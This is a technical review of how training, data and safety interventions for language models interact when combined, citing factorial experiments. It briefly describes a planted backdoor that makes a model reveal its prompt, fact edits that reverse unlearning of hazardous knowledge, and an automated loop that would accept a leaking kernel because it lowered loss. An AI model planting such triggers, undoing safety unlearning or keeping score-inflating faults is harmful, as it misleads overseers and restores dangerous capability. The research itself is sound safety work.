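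This resembles the earlier case of two components that help only together, where the effects measured by removal sum to more than the joint gain. The same arithmetic applies to the logarithms of compute gains. Gundlach and colleagues did not measure the gain from adding each of the four changes separately to the older transformer. If only pairs of changes interact, the product of those gains would be the joint gain squared, divided by 3.55, the product of the gains measured by removal. That is about 2.1× if the joint gain is 2.7×, and only 0.5× if it is 1.33×. In either case, a developer who tested the changes by adding them one at a time would have underestimated the combination.

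*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a plan for measuring each change both alone and in combination with others. The researchers first tested choices one at a time on a baseline, using an 8-billion-parameter model and math problems with checkable answers. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested removing each choice individually from the full recipe. A choice whose effect differs between the two tests interacts with at least one of the others.

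That comparison needs equal amounts of training. The baseline tests ran for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and the removal tests ran for 16,000, so if a choice's effect differs between them, the cause could be the longer run rather than the other changes. The researchers kept the baseline tests short because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. A choice can therefore pass a short test and still fail in a full run, even when nothing else changes.

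### Optimizers and tuning

An optimizer's benefit depends heavily on the settings and architecture used with it. Sengupta tuned the peak learning rate separately for each optimizer, using 0.002 for AdamW and 0.016 for Muon. The measured effect is therefore that of Muon together with its tuned settings. A developer who switched to Muon but kept the old learning rate would be testing a different change.

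Sengupta did not retune the learning rate for each architecture, so some of the interference between Muon and the hybrid could come from a learning rate that suits one architecture better than the other. Retuning might reduce the interference. Sengupta also cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that optimizer rankings depend on tuning and on the length of training.

A training schedule that works with one architecture can fail badly with another. In *ATMA*, a study of language models for long texts, Akbar (2026) used Muon successfully with several kinds of attention, but the same schedule failed on Raven, a model built around a fixed-size memory. The loss fell to 3.76 by step 625, climbed to 6.88 by step 1,125 and ended at 4.62. Akbar switched Raven to AdamW, which trained it stably. The failure was a single run, and Akbar points out that a different Muon schedule might have worked.

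Gundlach and colleagues had similar trouble with SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, and found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with it when the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) exceeded 128. In a small test with a batch size of 64, AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as SGD, but they cite other work in which good settings made SGD almost as efficient as AdamW. An interaction between an optimizer and an architecture is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer has tuned each combination of the two with equal care.

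### Code that fails only in some configurations

A code change that is harmless at one hyperparameter setting can be ruinous at another. While preparing the experiment, Sengupta found a fault in a GPU kernel, a small program that carried out the normalization step. When the rows of numbers passing through the kernel had a particular width in bytes, the kernel let each position use information from the next token. The loss became very low because the model had partial access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

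Tests at smaller widths had missed the fault. Sengupta exposed it by changing future tokens at the model's actual width and checking whether earlier outputs changed. The test had to cover both odd and even positions. Sengupta then replaced the formula and excluded the faulty runs.

This is an interaction between code and a hyperparameter. The faulty kernel worked correctly in the small model but leaked information at the larger width, where a sound kernel worked correctly. Developers routinely test new code on small models because it costs less, but no number of extra tests at the small width would have revealed this fault.

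The fault was also dangerous because it improved the score. An automatic process that kept whatever lowered the loss would have accepted it.

Another fault depended on the state of training. The part of the model that routes tokens to experts gave normal outputs, but its gradients became infinite or undefined when the routing scores were extremely small, so a test with ordinary scores would have passed. Sengupta saved a failing batch, replayed it, and found that a squared number in the gradient calculation had become too small for the computer to represent.

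Software features can conflict too. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models design, write and run experiments with little human help. In one set of experiments, a PyTorch feature that speeds up model code conflicted with how the agents' code prepared position encodings, and five experiments produced no valid score. This kind of failure wastes time but is easy to notice, unlike a leak that yields a plausible model with an excellent loss.

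### Recipes assembled by AI agents

AI agents can now run long sequences of such tests. In one task, Hogan and colleagues had agents look for the best way to train a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one GPU. The score was validation loss in bits per byte of text, so lower was better.

One of Hogan and colleagues' comparison methods copied Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a loop in which a model proposes a change, trains with it, and keeps or reverts it depending on the score. Over 50 iterations, the loop kept three improvements and reached 1.020 bits per byte, compared with 1.248 for a single attempt by the same model. Each change was tested on top of those already kept (a rolling baseline), so the final score includes any interactions among the three. But Hogan and colleagues do not report what each improvement would have achieved alone, so we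 can't tell whether the gains were additive.

The loop's result also depends on its starting point. On a different task, road traffic forecasting, the loop ended with a slightly higher error than a single attempt (0.0278 against 0.0269). Hogan and colleagues attribute this to path dependence, since the single attempt happened to start with a better architecture and the loop never moved far from its own.

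The full system allowed a wider search. When it used Claude Opus 4.6, it also tried recipes that stacked many known improvements at once.

| Recipe | Bits per byte | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| **Best result: plain 10-layer model** | 0.758 | 163,000 |
| **"Allstar", with six added techniques** | 0.772 | 113,000 |
| **"Kitchen sink"** | 0.819 | 77,000 |
| **"All tricks"** | 0.842 | 68,000 |

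The stacked recipes did worse than the plain model, but this isn't good evidence that the techniques interfere with each other. The techniques slowed training, and every run lasted 20 minutes, so the "all tricks" model saw fewer than half as many tokens as the plain one. The recipes also differed in depth and width, and the estimated noise from competition for GPUs, about 0.05 bits per byte, is larger than the gap between "allstar" and the plain model.

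The comparison suggests that changes can interact through a shared budget of training time. A technique that makes better use of each token may be worth a small slowdown on its own, but several such techniques together can slow training so much that the model trains on too few tokens in the time available, even if their effects per token add perfectly.

The results for Muon also differed between agents. With Opus 4.6, the system found Muon 5–12% worse than AdamW in six direct comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its best recipe used Muon alongside AdamW. Repeated searches by GPT-5.2 from identical inputs produced best scores between 0.964 and 1.020, so differences between searches are weak evidence about any single component. An agent that records "Muon is worse" as a general lesson may apply a result from one recipe to another where it doesn't hold.

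### From small models to large ones

In these experiments, large improvements in loss mostly persist when changes are combined. Muon and the hybrid together improve loss by less than the sum of their separate gains, while normalization and experts together improve it by more. The shortfall reported by Gundlach and colleagues is partly due to how they measured the separate gains. These results don't support a standard discount that a developer could apply to the sum of separate gains.

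It is also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on about 50,000 times as many tokens as Sengupta used in each run.

Gundlach and colleagues found that scale affects the gains from some changes more than others. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a loss of 4.4, which takes more computation. But the joint gain from the four newer changes stayed roughly constant across models from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A small experiment may therefore estimate some combined effects well and badly underestimate others, and experiments at a single scale can't distinguish the two cases.

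### When loss hides an interaction

Akbar's study shows that loss can mislead when it is the only measure. Akbar trained models of about 370 million parameters with every combination of three types of attention, five settings that shape the model's internal representations, and three changes that could each be on or off. Akbar trained each of the 120 combinations once, on a billion tokens. The experiment is a full factorial, so it has no aliasing, but it has no repeated runs from which to measure noise.

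One change added a memory, a running summary of the text so far. The models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, and Akbar then tested whether they could retrieve a five-token code hidden in 64,000 tokens of text. With Polar attention, a new method that separates which earlier tokens match from how strongly they match, memory raised accuracy in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 47.8 percentage points. In models with no position encoding, memory added only 4.6 points on average and often lowered accuracy. In models with rotary position encoding, a common method, accuracy was zero with or without memory. A developer who tested memory only with rotary encoding would have found no benefit on this task.

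Another change limited attention to a window of 1,024 tokens during training. The results below are for Polar attention with the other changes off.

| | Accuracy without window | Accuracy with window | Loss without window | Loss with window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without memory** | 0% | 0% | 3.323 | 3.343 |
| **With memory** | 92.5% | 30.0% | 3.169 | 3.174 |

The interaction in retrieval accuracy is 30.0 − 92.5 − 0 + 0 = −62.5 points. The window cuts accuracy from 92.5% to 30.0% when memory is present, but does no visible harm without memory, because accuracy is already 0%. The interaction in loss is only −0.015 nats. Because lower loss is better, this means the window does slightly less harm to loss when memory is present, the opposite of its effect on accuracy.

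Part of this is a floor effect, because the model without memory already scored zero and the window could not lower its score. But a floor effect can let a harmful change pass when it is tested separately. A developer who evaluated the window before adding memory would have found no loss of accuracy, because the model did not yet have the ability that the window damages.

The size of the interaction is less certain than its presence. Across the ten settings with Polar attention and memory, the window reduced accuracy by 25.5 points on average. It lowered accuracy in eight of them, but in one it raised accuracy from 32.5% to 78.8%. Each combination was run only once, so there is no way to tell how much of this variation comes from further interactions and how much from chance.

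Akbar also found that chance, or changes nobody intended to test, can matter a lot on long texts. Three models with no position encoding, trained on the same amount of data, finished with almost identical losses at 2,048 tokens.

| Training hardware and batch setting | Loss at 2,048 tokens | Loss at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **L40S GPU, 16 sequences at a time** | 2.8126 | 10.77 |
| **L40S GPU, 4 sequences at a time** | 2.8128 | 9.90 |
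| **L4 GPU, 4 sequences at a time** | 2.8160 | 4.07 |

Akbar noticed the difference only after moving training to new GPUs. Evaluating the models with another version of PyTorch did not change the results, and processing fewer sequences at a time did not restore the earlier performance. But the runs had no recorded common seed, so the cause could be the hardware, the starting parameters, the order of the data or a combination of these. A developer who compared the models only on short texts would have concluded that the new hardware had no effect and approved the move.

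## Experiments that combine changes to training data

Datasets, like optimizers, can need different hyperparameters, but developers often compare datasets without retuning. Wang and colleagues describe a common division of labor in AI companies. A data team trains small proxy models on several candidate data recipes, using the same hyperparameters for each so that the comparison is fair. It recommends the recipe with the best result, and a second team then tunes the large model's hyperparameters for that recipe. The data team's choice is reliable only if the recipes would rank the same after tuning.

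### Rankings that depend on the learning rate

Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, a large collection of web text, with a variant that removes repetitive documents more aggressively. For example, DCLM drops a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters, and the variant lowers that limit to 8%. They trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on each dataset at two similar learning rates, using three seeds. DCLM gave a better validation loss and better average accuracy on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the variant did better at the higher rate.

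This is an interaction between a data filter and a hyperparameter, because stricter filtering raises the loss at one learning rate and lowers it at the other. Any rescaling that keeps losses in the same order would preserve both the rise and the fall, so the interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

The fixed setting can therefore decide which recipe the data team recommends. Wang and colleagues argue that a recipe should be judged by the best result it can achieve when the hyperparameters are tuned for it:

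**score of recipe D = the lowest validation loss of a model trained on D, over all permitted hyperparameter settings**

Comparing data mixtures at a single learning rate can give a different winner than comparing each at its own best rate. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on six mixtures of web text, which varied in how much of the text a simple filter had rated as similar to Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% higher-rated text did best. When each mixture had its own best learning rate, the 50% mixture did best, and the 70% mixture was more than 0.05 worse, a gap roughly the size of Muon's average benefit in Sengupta's experiment. Mixtures with more of the higher-rated text needed higher learning rates, so a test at a high rate favored them.

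### Very low learning rates as a remedy

Tuning every proxy model for every recipe would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 recipes, using models from three families with 70 million to one billion parameters. The recipes differed in their mixture of sources, their original web collection, or how strictly they filtered for quality or removed duplicates. The study took more than 20,000 training runs.

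The measure of success was rank correlation, which is 1 if the small and large models put the recipes in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The large models had hyperparameters tuned for each recipe. When the small models used standard learning rates, their rank correlation with a large GPT-2 model was below 0.75. With rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. The correlation between a small GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Pythia model exceeded 0.95 when the small model's learning rate was at most one-thirtieth of the standard rate. A data team that used standard rates and kept only its top few recipes for the large model could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

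Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because low learning rates suppress the curvature term in the one-step expansion. They checked this by summing the first-order term over the first 2,000 steps of each proxy run. The sum predicted the tuned large model's ranking with a correlation of about 0.88, even at learning rates where the proxy's loss had a correlation below 0.4. So at high learning rates, the gradients still contained information about which data were better, but the loss no longer reflected it.

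Rankings were less sensitive to the other hyperparameters. When the learning rate was low, the correlation stayed above 0.90 for batch sizes from 32 to 256 and for a wide range of weight decay values (weight decay pulls parameters toward zero). It stayed above 0.85 when the amount of training data per parameter rose eightfold, though that test covered only 14 recipes. Batch size and weight decay could still matter at ordinary learning rates, where other interactions may be larger.

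The results of the remedy are good evidence that a developer can use small models to choose between complete recipes, but much weaker evidence about combining changes. None of the 23 recipes combines, for example, a stricter quality filter with stricter deduplication, so a team could pick the best version of each and still not know how they work together. Testing the two together at a low learning rate could understate any interaction.

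### Mixtures of data sources

Studies of data mixtures estimate how data sources interact. Applying the four-model formula to mixtures requires some care because the shares must sum to 100%, so a developer with a fixed token budget can't add code without removing other data.

Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, handle this constraint with a method that statisticians developed for recipes in the ordinary sense, such as food and chemical products. They reanalyzed RegMix, an earlier project that had trained 512 tiny language models on random mixtures of 17 sources. Their formula predicts the validation loss from the shares *x* of the sources:

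**loss = Σ βᵢ xᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ**

The first sum is the additive part, with one coefficient for each source. The second has one coefficient for each of the 136 possible pairs of sources. A pair's coefficient is negative if the two sources together give a lower loss than the additive part predicts. Mao and Du used a fitting method that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left 51 negative and 12 positive pair coefficients. The four largest in magnitude all involve web text, paired with scientific papers from arXiv (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), legal opinions (−2.31) and computer code from GitHub (−2.24).

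They then tested how well the formula ranked new mixtures, including some used to train much larger models. The table gives the rank correlations. The last row is for LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can represent more complicated interactions.

| Prediction method | 1 million parameters | 60 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Additive terms only** | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 |
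| **Additive and pairwise terms** | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 |
| **LightGBM** | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 |

The additive terms alone rank most pairs of mixtures correctly. Adding pairwise terms cuts the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 13.6% to 6.3% at one billion parameters. The model with pairwise terms has a small lead over LightGBM at that size, but the comparison used only 64 mixtures, so the lead could easily be chance. LightGBM is clearly ahead at the smaller sizes, which suggests that pairwise terms don't capture the whole relationship.

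The coefficients can be turned into an interaction between two changes. Suppose that change A moves a share *a* of the budget from source *k* to source *i*, and change B moves a share *b* from *k* to source *j*. Substituting the four mixtures into the interaction formula gives

**interaction = ab (βᵢⱼ − βᵢₖ − βⱼₖ)**

The interaction depends on the source that loses tokens as well as the two that gain them. Suppose change A moves 10% of the token budget from web text to arXiv papers, and change B moves another 10% to GitHub code. The terms for web text contribute 0.01 × (2.62 + 2.24), or about 0.049, to the interaction. Mao and Du don't state the coefficient for arXiv with GitHub, but it must be smaller in magnitude than the four largest coefficients they list and below the three largest positive ones. That puts the interaction between about 0.026 and 0.060. The combined model has a higher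 loss than the separate tests predict because both changes remove some of the web text that makes the added sources valuable.

Mao and Du interpret the negative coefficients as complementarity, meaning that web text and scientific papers help more together than separately. A simpler possible explanation is that web text has diminishing returns, so that the first few percent help more than the last few. Because the shares sum to 1, the square of one share can be rewritten as xₖ² = xₖ − Σ xₖxⱼ, where the sum covers all the other sources. Diminishing returns alone would therefore produce equal negative coefficients between web text and every other source. The seven strongest coefficients for web text range from −2.62 to −1.78, so diminishing returns could explain much of the pattern, but not the differences between those coefficients. The two changes in the example would interact under either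 explanation.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for interactions in 52 open models that other people had already trained, with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They grouped the training data into eight domains and fitted formulas to the models' results on 11 benchmarks. One formula let each domain change how quickly a benchmark improves with more data. A second added a term for each pair of domains, which is zero if either domain is absent. The largest positive terms were for code with science and code with math, and the clearest negative one was for math with books.

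However, the pairwise terms barely improved the predictions. The typical share of variation explained in models left out of the fitting rose from 0.906 to 0.912. Allowing for separate domains had improved predictions far more. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, it raised the share from 0.41 to 0.92.

Such estimates can also be confounded, because developers who include a lot of code may differ in other ways from those who don't. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore call their estimates associations. Their collection does include some controlled comparisons, in which the developers removed code, or both math and code, from the same training data. But measuring the interaction between code and math directly would also require a model trained with only the math removed, and they don't list one.

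They then trained new models to test the predictions. For each of three benchmarks, the mixture they expected to be best beat the one they expected to be worst, at both 30 million and 150 million parameters. But they chose these mixtures using only the effects of single domains, so the test doesn't confirm the pairwise terms. The single-domain predictions weren't perfect either, since the smaller model's supposedly best mixture for following instructions did worse than equal shares of every domain.

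The effects of changing a mixture may be close to additive near an existing recipe. *TiKMiX* (2025) generated 254 variations of one recipe by scaling each domain's share by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. It concludes that a linear combination of the domains' influences can model the results. This fits the large additive part in Mao and Du's analysis, although their mixtures ranged much more widely. Developers have better grounds for adding up the effects when they modestly adjust a mixture's proportions than when they redesign it.

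Domains may interact because the model has limited capacity. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that training divides this capacity among the domains according to their weights in the mixture and how hard they are to learn. If so, giving more weight to one domain changes how well the model learns the others, and a change to the code data could affect how well it learns medical text even if the two have nothing in common.

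### Removing groups of examples

Removing related examples together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, even in a very simple model. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training data, which consists of 100 numbers with an average of 10, and 50 of those numbers are 15. Removing one 15 lowers the average by about 0.05, and fifty times that is about 2.5. But removing all fifty lowers the average by 5, from 10 to 5. Each removal gives the remaining numbers more weight, which increases the effect of the next one.

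Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model. They are first-order approximations, so they suit small changes. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) added up these estimates for large groups of examples and found that the sums correlated with the actual effects of removing the groups. A formula that uses the curvature of the loss to take one step toward the retrained model was surprisingly accurate.

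A high correlation between estimated and actual effects doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. In the example with averages, the summed estimates for different groups of 50 would correlate perfectly with the actual effects but be about half the right size. A developer could use them to identify the most worrying group, but not to predict how much the model will change, which is what they would need to know to apply a safety threshold.

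The same study looked at groups of examples that shared an origin. In one case, a task about chemicals and diseases, each group contained the examples labeled by a single automatic rule. A rule's influence on the model correlated with the number of examples it had labeled, but not with its average accuracy. A developer who assessed such rules by accuracy alone could therefore underestimate the effect of a mediocre rule that labels many examples.

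Later methods add terms for how examples interact. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends a result by Basu and colleagues and finds that, beyond the first order, each example gets a weight that depends on the rest of the group, with more weight for examples whose own effect is close to that of the whole group. This result assumes that the third and higher derivatives of the loss are negligible, so it accounts for curvature but not for changes in curvature.

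These terms matter when a developer selects data. The most influential individual examples don't always form the best set, because several of them may be near-duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* recalculates the value of each remaining candidate after every selection. *ProxySPEX* (2025) studied CIFAR-10, the image set that Ilyas and colleagues used for their linear formulas, and found both kinds of interaction: very similar training images were redundant, while some images from different classes had a larger effect together. A linear formula can still be accurate despite such interactions, because they only need to be small on average.

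### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk provide the best direct evidence that small, targeted changes to data can be combined safely. To make pre-training experiments cheaper, they ran ten of them in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments modified 1.8%. One experiment inserted grade-school math problems. Another planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen string of characters. Others tested how much the model memorizes or forgets.

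The interventions had their intended effects. Math problems made up 0.09% of the data, but they raised accuracy on the easiest problems from 39.2% to 99.6%. The backdoor made the model reveal its prompt far more often when the chosen string appeared. The five experiments that repeated earlier studies all reproduced the original findings.

The experiments hardly changed the rest of the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared it with a baseline that had the same starting parameters and, apart from the interventions, the same data in the same order. The model with the experiments answered 55.15% of 10,000 held-out benchmark questions correctly, and the baseline answered 55.51% correctly.

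The replications show that the effects still appear when the experiments share a training run, but they can't show that the effects are the same size as they would be alone. The earlier studies used other models and data, and Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce those studies' conclusions rather than their exact numbers. Measuring the difference directly would have required a separate full training run for each experiment.

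The 1.8% figure also overstates how unusual the modified data were. About 2.6 billion of the 3.7 billion modified tokens came from the same distribution as the ordinary training data, so the model could have been trained on them anyway if the data had been shuffled differently. Text that differed from the ordinary data made up about 0.55% of the run.

### Testing for dependence

Before a long run, a developer would like to know whether the experiments will disturb one another. In symbols, Bordt and Pawelczyk's condition for independence is that, for every experiment *i* and any set *T* of other experiments,

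**Yᵢ(i alone) has the same distribution as Yᵢ(i together with T)**

With ten experiments, there are 511 possible sets of companions for each, so a complete check would involve 5,110 comparisons. They propose a much cheaper test, called continual pretraining dependence testing, which starts from a partly trained model:

1. Take a saved checkpoint and measure the outcome of every experiment without any intervention.
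2. Train the checkpoint for 100 more steps with the data for one experiment replacing about 1% of the tokens. Measure every outcome again, including those of the other experiments.
3. Return to the checkpoint and repeat this for each experiment.
4. Train the checkpoint once more with the data for all the experiments together.
5. Compare the changes with ordinary fluctuations, estimated from 2,000 steps of training without any intervention.

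The result is a table with a row for each intervention, a column for each outcome and a final row for all the interventions together. The diagonal cells show the effect of each intervention on its own outcome, and the other cells in those rows show spillovers. The 6.2-point gain on ARC-Challenge from training on ARC-Easy came from a positive control, in which Bordt and Pawelczyk tested benchmarks they expected to be related. They found no sign of dependence among their own experiments, and tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters led to the same conclusion.

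However, the spillover cells don't test whether an intervention's effect changes when it is combined with another. In the invented results below, neither intervention alone affects the other's outcome, but combining them removes most of the first one's effect.

| Data added | Change in outcome 1 | Change in outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention 1** | +10 | 0 |
| **Intervention 2** | 0 | +10 |
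| **Both** | +2 | +10 |

Both spillover cells are zero, but the interaction for outcome 1 is 2 − 10 − 0 = −8, which only the last row shows. The spillover cells don't test independence, because its definition compares runs that all include experiment *i*, and a spillover cell comes from a run without it. Comparing the last row with the diagonal tests independence directly, but only for the case where *T* contains all the other experiments.

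That comparison is still reasonable evidence that these interventions didn't interact strongly, because the combined run showed no visible disturbance. The comparison merges all the interactions affecting an outcome into one number, so a harmful interaction could go unnoticed if another canceled it. But cancellation in every outcome is very unlikely, and the combined run replaced about ten times as much data as each single run, which should have made problems easier to see.

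The test is less informative about weak interactions. Its margin for ordinary fluctuations is twice the range of the measurements taken without an intervention, and scores on the math problems naturally varied by around one percentage point. The positive control shows that the test can detect spillovers, but doesn't show that it can detect a known interaction.

The test also replaces a full run of 100,000 steps with 100 steps, so it can miss interactions that build up slowly. Bordt and Pawelczyk had to leave out one of the ten experiments because it studied whether a model can complete texts absent from its training data, and the checkpoint had already seen those texts. Brief extra training could not undo that. A developer who wants to know the effect of leaving data out of training from the start would have the same difficulty.

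### Small and unrelated changes

The two main sets of results are compatible. Wang and colleagues found reversals when they changed the character of the whole dataset and then altered the learning rate. Bordt and Pawelczyk kept the learning rate fixed, replaced a small part of the data with material on separate topics, and found that the effects did not interact. A new quality filter or deduplication rule is closer to the first case because it can affect documents throughout the dataset.

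Bordt and Pawelczyk acknowledge that their approach suits outcomes that respond strongly to small amounts of data. They warn that experiments may become dependent if one modifies a large fraction of the data or if two target similar behaviors. Both warnings apply to ordinary model development. Even if the changes in a post-training update are all small, several will often target the same few behaviors, such as being helpful, agreeing with the user or refusing a dangerous request.

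## Experiments that measure combined effects on behavior and safety

The four-model formula for interactions works for safety outcomes as well as for loss. A study of a single change doesn't provide enough results to use the formula, even if the change has alarming side effects.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests in a test set that the model fulfills. A lower rate is safer, so a positive interaction means that the model with both changes is less safe than one would predict from testing each change separately.

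### Two safety measures that backfire together

A safety prompt is a standing instruction, added to the user's message, that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested when developers should use one. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, on grade-school math problems, with or without a safety prompt in the training examples. They then sent the resulting models 400 harmful requests, again with or without the safety prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate over three seeds.

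| | No safety prompt in use | Safety prompt in use |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety prompt in training** | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| **Safety prompt in training** | 6.8% | 18.1% |

Using the safety prompt only in training or only in deployment makes the model safer, but using it in both makes the model less safe than never using it. The interaction is 18.1 − 6.8 − 1.1 + 11.0 = 21.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Training with the prompt lowers the rate when the prompt is absent in deployment and raises it when the prompt is present, so the interaction isn't an artifact of the scale.

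Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning on math problems erodes safety mostly for inputs formatted like the training examples. If those examples contain the safety prompt, the model becomes less safe in the same format that later requests will use. Before fine-tuning, the model fulfilled none of the 400 requests when they came with the safety prompt.

The study also covers two other kinds of safety prompt, one that repeats the reminder after the user's message and one that includes an example of a refusal. Their interactions, calculated from the published rates, are about 20 and 19 points. Training with either prompt did not help by itself, so the interaction can occur even when one of the two measures does not help alone.

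A developer who relied on two other tests could have chosen the least safe of the four combinations. On AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful requests, all four rates were below 0.4%. Accuracy on the math problems ranged from 30.0% to 33.5% and was highest with the safety prompt in both places.

One of the two changes is to deployment rather than training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about combining two changes to a training pipeline. It is still a strong reason to test a model with the prompt it will be deployed with.

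### Fact edits that reverse unlearning

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) combined it with knowledge editing, which changes individual facts, and with compression, which makes a model smaller. The study tested 417 combinations, mostly on Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair of changes in both orders.

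The test of unlearning was a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity. The original model answered 58% correctly, and random guessing would give 25%. The table shows three of the combinations. RMU is an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal representation of hazardous topics. GD, another unlearning method, trains the model to make hazardous text less likely while keeping its predictions on other text. GPTQ compresses the model by storing each weight in only four bits. LoRA and MEMIT are ways of editing facts the model has learned.

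| Changes | Unlearning alone | Other change alone | Both, unlearning first | Both, unlearning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RMU and GPTQ compression** | 29% | 56% | 27% | 45% |
| **GD and LoRA edits** | 26% | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| **RMU and MEMIT edits** | 29% | 57% | 30% | 29% |

The second row comes closest to showing a harmless change that causes a safety failure. On the original model, LoRA edits lowered the hazardous-knowledge score from 58% to 56%. After unlearning, the same kind of edit raised the score from 26% to 54%, reversing almost all of the unlearning. The interaction is 54 − 26 − 56 + 58 = 30 points. It is only 6 points when the edit comes before unlearning.

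The edits changed batches of 50 facts from a general question-answering dataset, so their content would not have suggested a risk. They also raised the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52% to 59%, so a developer who checked only general performance would have recorded an improvement.

This failure was specific to the combination of GD and LoRA edits. After GD, the other two editing methods left the hazardous-knowledge score at 28% or 29%. After RMU, LoRA edits left it at 29%. One possible explanation is that GD had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, and LoRA edits happened to undo the suppression.

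Order mattered for compression too. Compressing to 4 bits with GPTQ after RMU gave a score of 27%, exactly what adding the separate effects predicts. Using GPTQ before RMU left the score at 45%, an interaction of 18 points. But AWQ, another 4-bit method, gave 27% when applied before RMU. GPTQ gave 28% at 8 bits and 32% at 3 bits, so the score did not rise steadily with the amount of compression.

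Repeated unlearning runs varied by only about half a point, so chance is an unlikely explanation and tuning is a more plausible one. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that RMU was very sensitive to its settings, and that most of the settings they tried either left the model unaffected or badly damaged it. Settings that work on the original model may fail on a compressed one, just as a learning rate can suit one architecture but not another.

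A low hazardous-knowledge score can also be misleading. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues removed 35% of the model's weights and then applied GD, the model lost much of its general ability along with the hazardous knowledge. Its hazardous-knowledge score fell to 29%, but its MMLU score fell to 25%, which is no better than guessing.

The third row is evidence that some changes can be combined safely. RMU and MEMIT barely affected each other, even when Kolbeinsson and colleagues made both methods modify the same layers. They attribute this to the methods' precision, since RMU targets inputs on particular topics and MEMIT targets particular facts. This is similar to weight disentanglement, where the effects of changes add together because each change affects different inputs.

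Combining three changes caused no collapse either. Across all six orders of applying RMU, MEMIT and light pruning (removing some weights), the hazardous-knowledge score stayed between 27.6% and 31.3%. But in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the success rate of the fact edits ranged from 75% to 99% depending on the order.

### Safety training whose benefits don't add

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports a factorial experiment on two ways to protect a model's safety while fine-tuning it on ordinary tasks. Both methods add 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the safety examples, 350 pair a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 pair a helpful answer with a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

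"Exposure" trains the model to reproduce these answers. "Distillation" trains it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token in these answers. The table gives attack success rates on 240 harmful requests and over-refusal, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses. Each figure is an average over three task orders.

| | Mistral 7B: attack success | Mistral 7B: over-refusal | Llama-3 8B: attack success | Llama-3 8B: over-refusal |
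|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| **Exposure only** | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| **Distillation only** | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| **Both** | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| **Interaction, in points** | +29.0 | −15.7 | +33.6 | −15.5 |

A floor effect accounts for much of the large interactions in attack success. Adding the separate effects predicts an attack success rate of −21.9% for Mistral and −32.2% for Llama. Since no rate can fall below zero, the interactions had to be at least 21.9 and 32.2 percentage points. On Llama, either method alone nearly eliminates harmful answers, so adding the other can reduce them only slightly further.

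The floor doesn't fully explain Mistral's result, because the effect of distillation reverses with exposure. Distillation lowers the attack success rate from 69.6% to 46.7% without exposure, but raises it from 1.0% to 7.1% with exposure. A developer who tested distillation alone would have recorded it as a safety improvement, but adding it to exposure would have made harmful answers about seven times as common.

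A likely reason is that distillation pulls the model toward its original behavior. The original Mistral model fulfilled 52.1% of the harmful requests, so distillation lowers an attack success rate above that level and raises one far below it. Distillation also reduces over-refusal from 28.0% toward the original 4.8%, so a developer might reasonably accept the higher attack success rate.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked whether differences in procedure could have produced the interactions. The models with neither method had trained for slightly fewer steps, with differently arranged batches. When they replaced these models with a matched control, the interactions in attack success became 30.6 and 37.0 points. Across three seeds on one task order, the attack success rates had standard deviations of at most 2.5 points.

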